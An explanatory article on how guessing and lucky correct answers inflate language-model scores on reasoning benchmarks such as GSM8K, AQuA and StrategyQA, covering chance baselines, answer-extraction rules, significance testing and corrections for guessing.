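# Chance-Level Accuracy and Lucky Correct Answers on Reasoning Benchmarks

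## The three datasets and how answers on them are scored

A reasoning benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that take several steps of arithmetic, logic or background knowledge to work out. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. They usually score a model by final-answer accuracy, which is the share of questions on which its last stated answer matches the answer key, regardless of what the model wrote before it.

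Before giving a final answer, models usually write out some working, which researchers call a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or a rationale. This working helps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the common measure of its size) on school arithmetic. Its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone. But final-answer accuracy ignores the working. A model that guesses correctly, or makes two mistakes that cancel out, gets the same mark as a model that solved the problem, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many right answers came from sound reasoning.

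How much lucky correct answers matter depends on the model, the questions, and above all the form of the answer. Of three well-known datasets, GSM8K has numerical answers, AQuA has five lettered options per question, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no answers.

### What the questions look like

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI created GSM8K (GSM is short for "grade school math"). Human writers composed its roughly 8,500 word problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. In one problem, slightly reworded here, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person eats. Four batches of two dozen make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. Every problem takes two to eight such steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

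Cobbe and colleagues chose easy concepts deliberately. They wanted problems that were hard but not impossible for the large models of 2021, so that differences between methods and model sizes would show up in the scores. They also wanted each problem to be unlike the others, because earlier collections had many near-copies that differed only in names and numbers, and a model could do well on those by matching a template. They asked the writers to explain their solutions in ordinary sentences, in whatever style came naturally, hoping to learn something about how models reason in words.

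AQuA is older, and its mathematics is harder. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected 34,202 multiple-choice problems like those in the GMAT and GRE, the American admission tests for graduate study, and paid online workers to write about 70,000 similar ones. One problem is to find the probability that two cards drawn at random from a pack of 52 are both kings. The options are 2/1223, 1/122, 1/221, 3/1253 and 2/153. There are 1,326 possible pairs of cards and 6 pairs of kings, so the probability is 6/1326, or 1/221, which is option C.

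Each AQuA problem comes with the correct letter and a written rationale. Ling and colleagues built the dataset for the rationales, which they compared to the working that examiners require of students as evidence of understanding. They wanted a model to learn to solve algebra problems by producing such working and choosing the letter only at the end. The model is given the five options along with the question because some problems are easiest to solve by trying each option. The original test set had 250 problems, but later researchers generally report 254.

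StrategyQA involves almost no arithmetic. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), at Tel Aviv University and the Allen Institute for AI, designed it to measure the ability to find reasoning steps that a question leaves unstated. They named their paper after its best-known question, *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* The solver has to see that the answer depends on dates, recall when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, and compare the two. The question "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" would have made those steps explicit.

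To get such questions, the researchers gave each writer the title of a Wikipedia article, such as *silk*, and the answer the question had to have. A panel of models then attempted each new question, and the researchers threw out those that most of the panel could answer, more than half of the total. Each of the remaining 2,780 questions comes with a breakdown into steps and the Wikipedia paragraphs that support them. When the researchers answered 100 of the questions with access to Wikipedia, they got 87% right. Their best model without human-supplied help got about 66%.

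StrategyQA is officially split into 2,290 training questions and 490 test questions, but few later papers keep to this split. Many draw their own test set from the 2,290 training questions. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, tested on 687 of them, and *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) tested on 458. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes the dataset as the 2,290 questions alone. StrategyQA accuracies from two papers may therefore come from very different sets of questions.

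### From a page of text to a mark

Models answer in running text, so a program has to extract the final answer and compare it with the number, letter or word in the answer key. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) describe a typical set of rules for this in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*. For a numeric question, their program looks for the value after four hash signs, the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions. If there isn't one, it takes the last number in the text. For a multiple-choice question, it looks for a letter after a phrase such as "answer is", and for a yes/no question it needs one clear yes or no. If the program finds no answer, the response counts as wrong.

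These rules leave the trace out entirely, and an invented problem in the style of GSM8K shows the consequence. A school buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and shares the pencils equally among 3 classes. Each class then lends 4 pencils to the library. How many does each class have left? The sound solution is 6 × 12 = 72 pencils, 72 ÷ 3 = 24 for each class, and 24 − 4 = 20. Now suppose a model writes: "There are 6 boxes and 4 pencils, so 6 × 4 = 24. The library takes 4, so 24 − 4 = 20." The first step is nonsense. It multiplies the boxes by the pencils on loan, and the 12 and the 3 never come into it. The last number is nevertheless 20, the key has 20, and the model receives full marks. (With 15 pencils to a box the right answer would be 26, and the bad method would still give 20.)

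*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes this kind of last-number matching on GSM8K as intentionally strict. It is strict in that a single arithmetic slip usually makes the final number wrong, and the answer then gets no credit. But an answer with a bad step still gets full credit if its final number is right.

Scoring can also underrate a model. *Precision on Demand* (2026) tests a small model on GSM8K with a limit of 384 tokens, or word fragments, per answer; a solution that hits the limit usually has no final answer yet and is scored as wrong. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), one large model was told to put its answer in a box but wrote the bare answer in 31,129 of 38,251 GSM8K outputs, and a strict scoring program could read none of those 31,129. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open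 Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the scoring program found no answer in at least 95.8% of Phi-4-Reasoning's GSM8K outputs, so the model could not have scored much above 4% however well it reasoned.

*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) shows how much an ordinary model's score can depend on the program that reads its answers. Human graders marked 100 GSM8K answers from Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and found 81 right. A widely used automatic test suite marked only 22 right, while the researchers' own answer-reading program marked 84 right. They chose GPT-4-Turbo, a larger model, for the marking because it agreed with the human graders almost every time. Before treating a very low accuracy as evidence that a model can't reason or was guessing, one has to know how many of its answers the program failed to read.

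### Students trained on a teacher's traces

The final answer is also used to filter training data. Small models take little compute to run but were, until recently, poor at multi-step problems. One remedy is to train a small model, the student, to imitate the reasoning that a large model, the teacher, writes out for many questions.

Ho and colleagues, at the Korean institute KAIST, gave each training question to a teacher model with 175 billion parameters, added "Let's think step by step", and collected the trace and final answer. They discarded every case in which the final answer differed from the answer key. They then trained the student model on the remaining cases so that it would respond to a new question with a similar trace, followed by an answer. Their students were between 25 and 2,500 times smaller than the teacher.

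The middle step is the weak one because it keeps any trace that ends in the right answer. The pencil solution above would pass, and the student would be trained to copy it. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their filter does not guarantee correct reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers. Cobbe and colleagues had met the same problem the year before, when they trained a second model, a verifier, to tell good GSM8K solutions from bad ones. To make its training data, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one by its final number alone. They noted that some of the solutions labelled good had reached the right number through flawed reasoning. Researchers still train models on a teacher's traces. *MIND* (2026) proposes a new version of the practice and includes GSM8K and StrategyQA among its tests.

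Ho and colleagues also read a random sample of their student models' outputs. They concluded in an appendix that GSM8K and AQuA were too difficult for any of the small students, and that even the correct answers were "usually correct only by chance". They gave examples to support this but no count.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

That remark concerned student models with at most 6.7 billion parameters, built on the GPT-3 models of 2020. The best of them answered fewer than 7% of the GSM8K questions correctly. Models of that size now do far better. The table lists GSM8K results from Srivastava and colleagues, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation*, and *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Olmo Hybrid* compares base models, which have not had the later training that teaches models to follow instructions.

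| Model | Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 46.8% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 84.7% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 91.8% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 83.5% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, base | 7 billion | 75.2% | *Olmo Hybrid* |
| Qwen3, base | 8 billion | 84.2% | *Olmo Hybrid* |
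| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 81.9% | *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | about 88–91% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | about 94% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | about 94% | Wang and colleagues |

*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports 67.5% even for a model with fewer than a billion parameters. The rows for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters show that small differences in the table are unreliable, since prompts, question samples and answer-reading programs differ between papers and can move a score by several points.

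In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own results that a model would need 10,000 trillion parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. They called the extrapolation naive, and it assumed their training method and data. A model more than three million times smaller has since passed 80%. Whether a benchmark is hard depends on the model as well as the questions. GSM8K was hard for a 6.7-billion-parameter student model in 2022 but is not hard for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more and better text, so a finding about lucky correct answers from the first model can't be assumed to hold for the second.

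GSM8K has become too easy to be informative about the strongest models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the best scores on the major benchmarks passed 90% one after another between 2020 and 2025. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores cluster near the top and no longer separate one model from another. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that models with the same accuracy may still solve the same questions in different ways. In its experiments, the traces of correct solutions held information about ability that the scores no longer provided.

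The closest recent result for AQuA is on MathQA, a subset of its problems that other researchers cleaned up in 2019. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B-A3B scores about 90% on MathQA. Ho and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter teacher model had earlier scored 34% on AQuA itself.

StrategyQA seems further from saturated, though the evidence is less clear. Şenol and colleagues report 70.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the lighter commercial models of 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5's score is below the 66% that Geva and colleagues' best model reached in 2021, partly because the older model was trained on StrategyQA questions. Şenol and colleagues' program also marks a response wrong if it lacks one unambiguous yes or no, so a model that hedges or mentions both words before concluding can lose marks for an answer that a human reader would accept.

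## What guessing earns on each dataset

When Ho and colleagues wrote that their students' correct answers were usually correct only by chance, they were comparing the students with a guesser that can't solve the problems but answers anyway. The chance level is how often the guesser is right. It depends on how the guesser chooses, so a chance level means little unless the guessing rule is stated. On AQuA, picking a letter at random is right one time in five on average, but always picking C may be right more or less often than that.

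If a guesser ignores the question, its expected accuracy is the sum of q(a) × p(a) over all possible answers a. Here q(a) is the probability that the guesser gives the answer a, and p(a) is the share of questions whose right answer is a.

### Guessing without reading the question

A uniform guesser picks each of m options with probability 1/m, so its expected accuracy is also 1/m, which is 20% on AQuA and 50% on StrategyQA. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) points out that this holds even when some options are correct more often than others. Where the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/m over the questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) calculates it this way for a set of exam questions from Tel Aviv University and gets 28%.

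A model can score below 20% on AQuA, because guessing averages 20% only if every response contains a readable answer. Two GPT-2 models that Ho and colleagues prompted with worked examples scored 3.9% and 0.4%, probably because they seldom produced a letter.

A guesser who always gives the most common answer scores that answer's share of the test, which researchers call the majority baseline. On StrategyQA's official test set, 46.1% of the answers are "yes", so always saying "no" scores 53.9%, the figure that Geva and colleagues report. They kept the two answers close to balance by asking question writers more often for whichever answer was behind. On a less balanced test, always giving the most common answer beats uniform guessing by a wider margin. The validation set of the Russian Commitment Bank has three labels, so uniform guessing scores 33%, but Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021)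 found in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* that one label covers 52.7% of the set.

Guessing in proportion to frequency falls between these two rules. The guesser gives each answer as often as it occurs in the key, so expected accuracy is the sum of the squares of the answers' shares. Ho and colleagues' main results list random guessing at 0.00% on GSM8K, 20.00% on AQuA and 50.00% on StrategyQA, but an appendix lists 1.01%, 20.44% and 50.18% without explanation. Proportional guessing probably explains the difference. On StrategyQA, a split of 53% "no" to 47% "yes" would give exactly 50.18%, and the questions they drew their test set from are 46.8% "yes".

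If that reading is right, the appendix also limits how often the most common answer can occur. A sum of squared shares is never larger than the largest share and never smaller than its square. The most common GSM8K answer must then be correct for between 1.01% and about 10% of the test questions, or 14 to 132 of the 1,319. The share could be near 10% only if nearly every other question had a unique answer, so a few per cent is more likely. AQuA has only five answer letters, and similar reasoning gives the most common one a share of between about 21% and 26%.

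The usual 0% chance level for GSM8K is slightly too low. It would be right if guesses were spread evenly over an endless list of numbers, but the answers to school word problems are mostly small whole numbers, since they count cookies, people or dollars. Models' guesses also cluster. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. Past a certain length the models lost count, and answers that were off by more than ten tended to be the same round numbers whatever the true count was. Counting symbols is a different task from solving word problems, but if a model guesses certain numbers more often in both, and some of those numbers are common in the answer key, then the expected score from guessing, the sum of q(a) × p(a), rises above zero.

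The makers of some newer tests try to keep the score from guessing low. SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, and MMMU Pro, which includes pictures, offer up to ten options where older tests had four or five. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that has become a common test for language models, requires a whole number from 0 to 999. For FrontierMath, a 2024 collection of research-level problems, the research organisation Epoch AI asked for answers that would be hard to guess without doing the mathematics, often very large numbers or complicated expressions.

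The table sets the rules side by side. Its last row is for models that read the question but write no reasoning.

| Rule | AQuA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 20% | 50% | about 0% |
| In proportion to frequency (inferred from Ho and colleagues) | 20.4% | 50.2% | 1.0% |
| Always the commonest answer | about 21–26% (inferred) | 53.9% | 1–10% (inferred) |
| Ho and colleagues' students trained on answers alone | 15.4–29.9% | 50.2–65.2% | 0.4–6.1% |

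### Answering from the options alone

A guesser can also look at the options without reading the question. This might help on AQuA, but not on StrategyQA, where the options are always "yes" and "no", or on GSM8K, which has no options. In the AQuA problem about two kings, the options 1/122 and 1/221 have the same digits in a different order, which suggests that someone made one by scrambling the other. A guesser who noticed this and picked one of the two would have an even chance of being right.

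Language models can pick up much fainter signs. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) tested Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, on four multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge. They scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its words, averaged over the option's length, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. They did this once with the question before each option and once with the option alone.

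| Test | Uniform guessing | Gopher, options only | Gopher, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

Gopher scored 80.5% on PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do a household task. That is 30 points above chance but only 7 points above the same model's score when it saw only the two options and not the task. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried always choosing the longest option and always choosing the most common label, but these simpler rules didn't reveal the problem because both did about as well as uniform guessing. On HellaSwag, the options-only score rose from 25.8% for a model with 44 million parameters to 57.0% for Gopher, so part of the improvement that comes with size on such a test is better guessing.

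Models can also beat uniform guessing on recent benchmarks when they see only the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports options-only accuracies of 34% on SuperGPQA, against 10% for uniform guessing, and 51% on MMMU Pro with both the question and the picture removed. Having ten options therefore does not guarantee a chance level near 10%. The paper suggests that wrong options written by language models make the correct one easier to guess. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tried five wordings of an options-only prompt on 400 legal questions with four options each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got at least 46.3% with every wording and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at least 31.0%, while Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at 25%, the same as uniform guessing. Longer reasoning seems to add little. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic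 Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models that reasoned at much greater length did not do significantly better from the options alone.

A high options-only score is harder to interpret. The model might exploit a careless distractor, or it might infer the missing question from the options and answer it properly. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, helps separate the two by prompting the model to choose an answer and guess the missing question, then prompting a model to compare that guess with the real question. A high options-only score also doesn't show that a model uses such shortcuts when it can see the question. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend judging a model by the gap between its full score and its options-only score. This is a sensible precaution, but a model may be able to solve a question that it could also have guessed, and *Answer Matching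 Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* warns against assuming that it used the shortcut.

In a related check, *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) pairs each question with the options of a different one. A model that reads the question should then fall to chance. The paper also reports that uniform guessing scores 25.04% on its test set, while always picking the option that was most often correct in training, without using the question, scores 28.09%. With 3,842 questions, a gap of 3 points is too large to attribute to luck.

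### Reading the question but writing no reasoning

A stricter comparison uses a model that sees the whole question and answers immediately. Even simple rules about wording can do well. In the Russian Commitment Bank, a model must decide whether a sentence follows from another text, contradicts it, or does neither. Iazykova and colleagues found that when the sentence had five to seven words, "neither" was the right label 70% of the time. Such rules often matched or beat the large language models of 2021 on the Russian benchmark.

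Geva and colleagues took precautions against such patterns in StrategyQA. Besides using a fixed panel of models to screen out easy questions, they continually trained three more models on the questions collected so far and rejected any new question that all three got right. They also used different writers for the training and test sets, so that a model couldn't score higher on the test by learning one writer's habits.

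RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was trained to answer StrategyQA questions with a single yes or no. It wrote no steps and had no access to Wikipedia, and it scored 63.6%, almost 10 points above the majority baseline. Its score was the same when it was given paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. With paragraphs that human annotators had chosen as evidence, it scored 70.7%. A version that also received answers to the intermediate steps reached 72.0%, only about 8 points above the model that saw just the question.

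RoBERTa's 63.6% seems to come mainly from earlier training. Before StrategyQA, Geva and colleagues had trained it on other question datasets, including two of yes/no questions. A version without that training scored 53.6% even with retrieved paragraphs, no better than always answering "no". Broad associations may be enough for many of the questions. For example, StrategyQA breaks "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" into three steps (where penguins live, what conditions that habitat has, whether Miami has them), but a model trained on text that rarely mentions penguins and Miami together can answer "no" without any of them.

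Ho and colleagues' results support this. For each of 12 small models, they trained one version on a teacher model's reasoning traces and another on questions and bare answers. The version trained on bare answers scored higher on StrategyQA in 11 of the 12 cases. Their largest student, with 6.7 billion parameters, got 65.2% when it answered at once and 55.0% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Models of this kind score in the low sixties on StrategyQA without any written reasoning, so a score in that range is weak evidence of reasoning, and a score just above 50% is weaker still.

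On GSM8K, a model can reach 5 or 6% accuracy without writing any steps. This is well above blind guessing and a more useful reference point than 0%. The same 6.7-billion-parameter student solved 6.1% of the 1,319 test questions when trained on bare answers and 6.75% when trained on traces, a difference of eight questions. The smallest GPT-3 student did better without traces, at 5.1% against 3.1%. Cobbe and colleagues had found a similar accuracy, 5.2%, for their model that gave only the answer.

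The comparison measures how much of a score needs no visible reasoning, not how much comes from guessing in the strict sense. A model that writes no reasoning can still do some calculation internally, and the easiest GSM8K problems have only two steps. It can also combine the numbers in the question in a familiar way, as the faulty pencil solution did, and sometimes get the right total.

On AQuA, a trained student may also benefit from memory. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) found near-copies of about 30% of AQuA's test questions in its training data, where they make up around 2% of the set. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* reports that some of the online workers changed little more than the values in an existing question, which could explain the near-copies. Ho and colleagues drew 10,000 AQuA training questions at random, so their sample would be expected to include about 200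 near-copies. Their students could therefore beat 20% by recalling a familiar problem and the letter of its answer.

### How far from chance is far enough

A guesser's score varies from one attempt to the next, so a model's accuracy is evidence against guessing only if guessing would rarely produce it. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each score. If a guesser answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, independently, the expected accuracy is p and the standard deviation, the typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of guessers score within two standard deviations of p.

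AQuA's test set has 254 questions, so the standard deviation of a uniform guesser's score is √(0.2 × 0.8/254), or 2.5 percentage points. About 95% of uniform guessers would score between 15% and 25%. Ho and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter student, trained on reasoning traces, got 61 questions right, or 24.0%. That is 4 points above the 20% expected from guessing, but roughly one uniform guesser in 15 would do at least as well, so the result does not rule out guessing.

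The other students built on GPT-3 strengthen the case. Ho and colleagues trained models of three sizes, once on short traces from the teacher and once on longer ones. The six AQuA scores are 23.6%, 19.7%, 24.0%, 15.4%, 18.9% and 18.9%. They average 20.1%, and all are within the guessers' range. The 24.0% might have passed for a small success on its own, but next to the other five scores it looks like the upper end of ordinary variation.

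A score consistent with guessing doesn't prove that the student only guessed. A student that could solve one problem in 20 and guessed the rest would also average 24%, and 254 questions are too few to distinguish it from one that guessed every answer. The distinction is somewhat easier to make on StrategyQA. On Ho and colleagues' 687 test questions, the standard deviation at 50% is 1.9 points, so 95% of uniform guessers would score between about 46% and 54%. The same student scored 55.0%, just outside that range but only one standard deviation above the roughly 53% that always answering "no" would earn.

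These calculations depend on the number of different questions rather than the total number of answers. Gabay and colleagues asked each model every exam question five times with each of two prompts, but a model's five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. On 200 questions, the standard deviation at their chance level of 28% is about 3 percentage points. The two small models they tested scored 31.0% and 21.9% on the multiple-choice questions, and Gabay and colleagues concluded that neither was significantly above random guessing.

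A binomial test can also reject only the guessing rule it assumes. RoBERTa's 63.6% on 490 StrategyQA questions is more than four standard deviations above the majority baseline, so RoBERTa was not just answering "no" every time. But it wrote no reasoning, and the test can't show whether it reasoned at all.

### The best of many tries

The calculation changes if researchers test many versions of a model and report the best, because among enough random guessers, one will do well. Yauney and Mimno propose comparing the best of t versions with the maximum random baseline, which is the expected accuracy of the best of t random guessers.

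Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, which comes from the binomial distribution. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best score is exactly k is therefore F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. The expected best accuracy is the sum of each k times its probability, divided by n. With t = 1, this is the ordinary chance level. On a yes/no test with 100 questions, the expected best accuracy reaches 57.5% with 10 guessers, but with 1,000 questions it takes more than 10,000 guessers to get that high.

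To see how often this matters, Yauney and Mimno ran six language models of about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tests, using at most 200 questions per task. Prompts for such models usually include a few solved examples, and accuracy can depend heavily on which examples are chosen. They tried up to 200 choices for each model and task, with one, two or four examples in the prompt, and kept the best result in each case. Of the 288 best results, 255 beat the ordinary chance level but only 199 beat the maximum random baseline. The other 56, or 22% of the 255, were no better than the best score expected from as many random guessers as there were choices of examples. These cases were concentrated in a few tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and identifying languages. On StrategyQA, one of the 16 tasks, every result that beat the chance level also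 beat the maximum random baseline.

They had compressed the models heavily to make the tasks harder, and 200 tries is a lot. When they applied the baseline to other researchers' published results, which came from as few as 10 prompts per task or as many as 1,000 questions, between 3% and 10% of the results that had beaten ordinary chance failed to beat it. But the baseline requires knowing t, the number of times the validation data was used, and papers rarely report that. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023 on this kind of prompting, three reported the best accuracy over several prompts, and only one of those three reported t.

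In part of their work, Ho and colleagues trained nine student models, based on the openly available T5, Flan-T5 and GPT-2, for up to 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and reported each model's best test accuracy across those epochs. If 20 such tests were independent, the maximum random baseline on AQuA would be about 24.7%, and the best of 20 uniform guessers would get 61 or more questions right about three times in four.

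The nine students trained on traces scored between 22.0% and 29.9% on AQuA, and five of them scored below 24.7%, the expected best score of 20 independent guessers. That threshold is somewhat too high because the epochs are not independent. A student after 12 epochs is nearly the same model as after 11 and repeats many of its answers, so 20 epochs give fewer chances of a lucky score than 20 separate guessers. A fair threshold lies between 20% and 24.7%, and is closer to 24.7% for models whose scores vary a lot from epoch to epoch, as Ho and colleagues say T5's did. They also suspect that better training settings would have raised the scores, and they advise others to choose settings on separate validation data. The ordinary chance level of 20% applies again when the chosen model is tested once on questions that played no part in the choice.

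Three of the nine students scored 28.3%, 29.1% and 29.9%, which is more than uniform guessing and a lucky choice of epoch can easily explain. Reasoning is still not the obvious explanation. When Ho and colleagues trained the same nine models on answer letters alone, the models averaged 26.0%, compared with 25.7% when trained on reasoning traces. The smallest, a T5 model with 60 million parameters, scored 29.9% without traces, the same as the best student that wrote out its reasoning. A student could reach this level by favoring the most common letter or by remembering near-copied questions.

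### When a model may answer many times

Guessing raises scores most when each question allows several attempts. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to find out whether a model can reach a solution at all, even if only rarely. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues plotted GSM8K results for both 1 guess and 100 guesses. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 128 GSM8K problems and graded only the final answer.

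If a guesser has probability c of being right on each independent attempt, the probability of being right at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ. On AQuA, where c is 0.2, ten attempts give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. On StrategyQA, where c is 0.5, five attempts give 97%. Numerical answers are harder to guess, but many attempts can still make a correct guess likely. On a test with 1,000 equally likely whole-number answers, a guesser has a 0.1% chance of being right in one attempt and a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024.

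On GSM8K, the chance of a lucky guess varies by question, because a guesser who prefers common answers will soon try 10 or 20 but may never try 1,347. This variation makes the average pass@k lower than the formula gives for the average c. For an average c of 1%, as in Ho and colleagues' appendix, the formula gives 64% at k = 100, and a blind guesser would score below that. At 10,000 attempts, the variation lowers pass@k much less, because even an answer guessed once in 1,000 attempts is almost certain to turn up.

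The formula can overstate what guessing contributes because a model's guesses aren't independent. A model that keeps making the same mistake may give the same wrong number in most of its samples and gain little from more of them. But a model can also do better than a blind guesser by trying different combinations of the numbers in the question. A high pass@k at large k can therefore reflect real solutions, lucky guesses, or both, and distinguishing them requires reading the traces behind the correct answers.

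## Correcting an accuracy for guessing

A score well above the chance level can still include many lucky guesses, because a model that solves some questions may guess at the rest. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains how examiners of human students have long estimated the number of such guesses. The method assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks at random among the question's C options. For each guess that succeeds, C − 1 others fail on average, so W wrong answers imply about W/(C − 1) lucky ones. The corrected score is R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers. A student who gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a five-option test, and leaves 13 blank, probably got 3 of the 25 by guessing, so the corrected score is 22.

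When a model answers every question, its accuracy is enough for the calculation. Let s be the share of questions whose answers the model knows, and c the share of its guesses that succeed. Its accuracy is then

A = s + (1 − s)c,

which rearranges to

s = (A − c)/(1 − c).

The lucky guesses make up (1 − s)c of all questions, so the lucky share of the correct answers is (1 − s)c/A.

### Known and lucky answers on AQuA and GSM8K

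Ho and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter teacher model answered 87 of the 254 AQuA questions correctly, or 34.25%. With c at 20%, s is (0.3425 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 18%, and the lucky share is about 48%. That would make about 45 of the correct answers known and 42 lucky. Their 6.7-billion-parameter student answered 61 correctly. Its s is about 5% and its lucky share about 79%, or roughly 13 known answers and 48 lucky ones.

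These estimates are rough because they come from only 254 questions. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from 19.2% to 29.6% for the student's accuracy, which puts s between −1% and 12%. That range includes zero, so the student's correct answers may all have been lucky, though the lucky share could be as low as 59%. The teacher's interval for s, 11% to 25%, excludes zero, and its lucky share lies between 37% and 62%. If the formula's assumptions hold, most of the student's correct AQuA answers were lucky, as Ho and colleagues said.

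They said the same of GSM8K, but there the result depends almost entirely on c. The student got 89 of the 1,319 questions right. If its guesses succeed 1% of the time, the rate in Ho and colleagues' appendix, only about 12 of the 89 were lucky. At 3.5%, half of them were. At 6.1%, the accuracy of the same model trained on bare answers, about 90% were. The true rate probably lies between 1%, which assumes blind guessing, and 6.1%, which may include some real calculation.

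### Putting different tests on one scale

Researchers who compare language models mostly use the formula to make scores from different tests comparable. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) trained models on Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text. They converted each test accuracy to (accuracy − b)/(1 − b), where b is the accuracy of uniform guessing, and then averaged the results over many tests. On this scale, guessing scores 0 on every test and a perfect performance scores 1. Their best Arabic model averaged 0.161, which is above chance because any positive score on this scale is, even though a raw accuracy of 16.1% would be below chance on a five-option test.

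Some benchmarks apply the correction question by question. On *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options, which varies by question. A wrong answer therefore loses a full point when there are two options and a quarter of a point when there are five. *AusClinBench* (2026), on Australian clinical policy, has questions with several parts and multiplies the chances of guessing each part correctly. A question with two yes/no parts and one choice among four options has a chance level of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/16. *AusClinBench* sets the chance of guessing a number at zero, the same convention that gives GSM8K a chance level of 0%.

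A corrected score is negative when a model does worse than chance. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, keeps negative scores, so they lower a model's average. If researchers replaced negative scores with zero, guessers' unlucky scores would no longer fully offset their lucky ones. On a test with AQuA's size and format, uniform guessers would then average a little over 1 point instead of 0.

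Within a single test, the correction usually leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Frary points out that if nobody leaves a question blank, corrected scores are the original scores on a stretched and shifted scale. The ranking can change only if test-takers may decline to answer. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) recommends letting models decline and deducting points for wrong answers, to deter guessing. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this on 31 models, deducting 1/(C − 1) for each wrong answer. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by plain accuracy, probably in part because the models rarely declined to answer on the easier two of the three tests.

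### Partial knowledge and tempting wrong answers

The formula assumes that a test-taker knows an answer completely or not at all. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". Frary reports that human examinees do better than chance when they go back and answer questions they had left blank. They evidently knew something about those questions, though not enough to feel sure.

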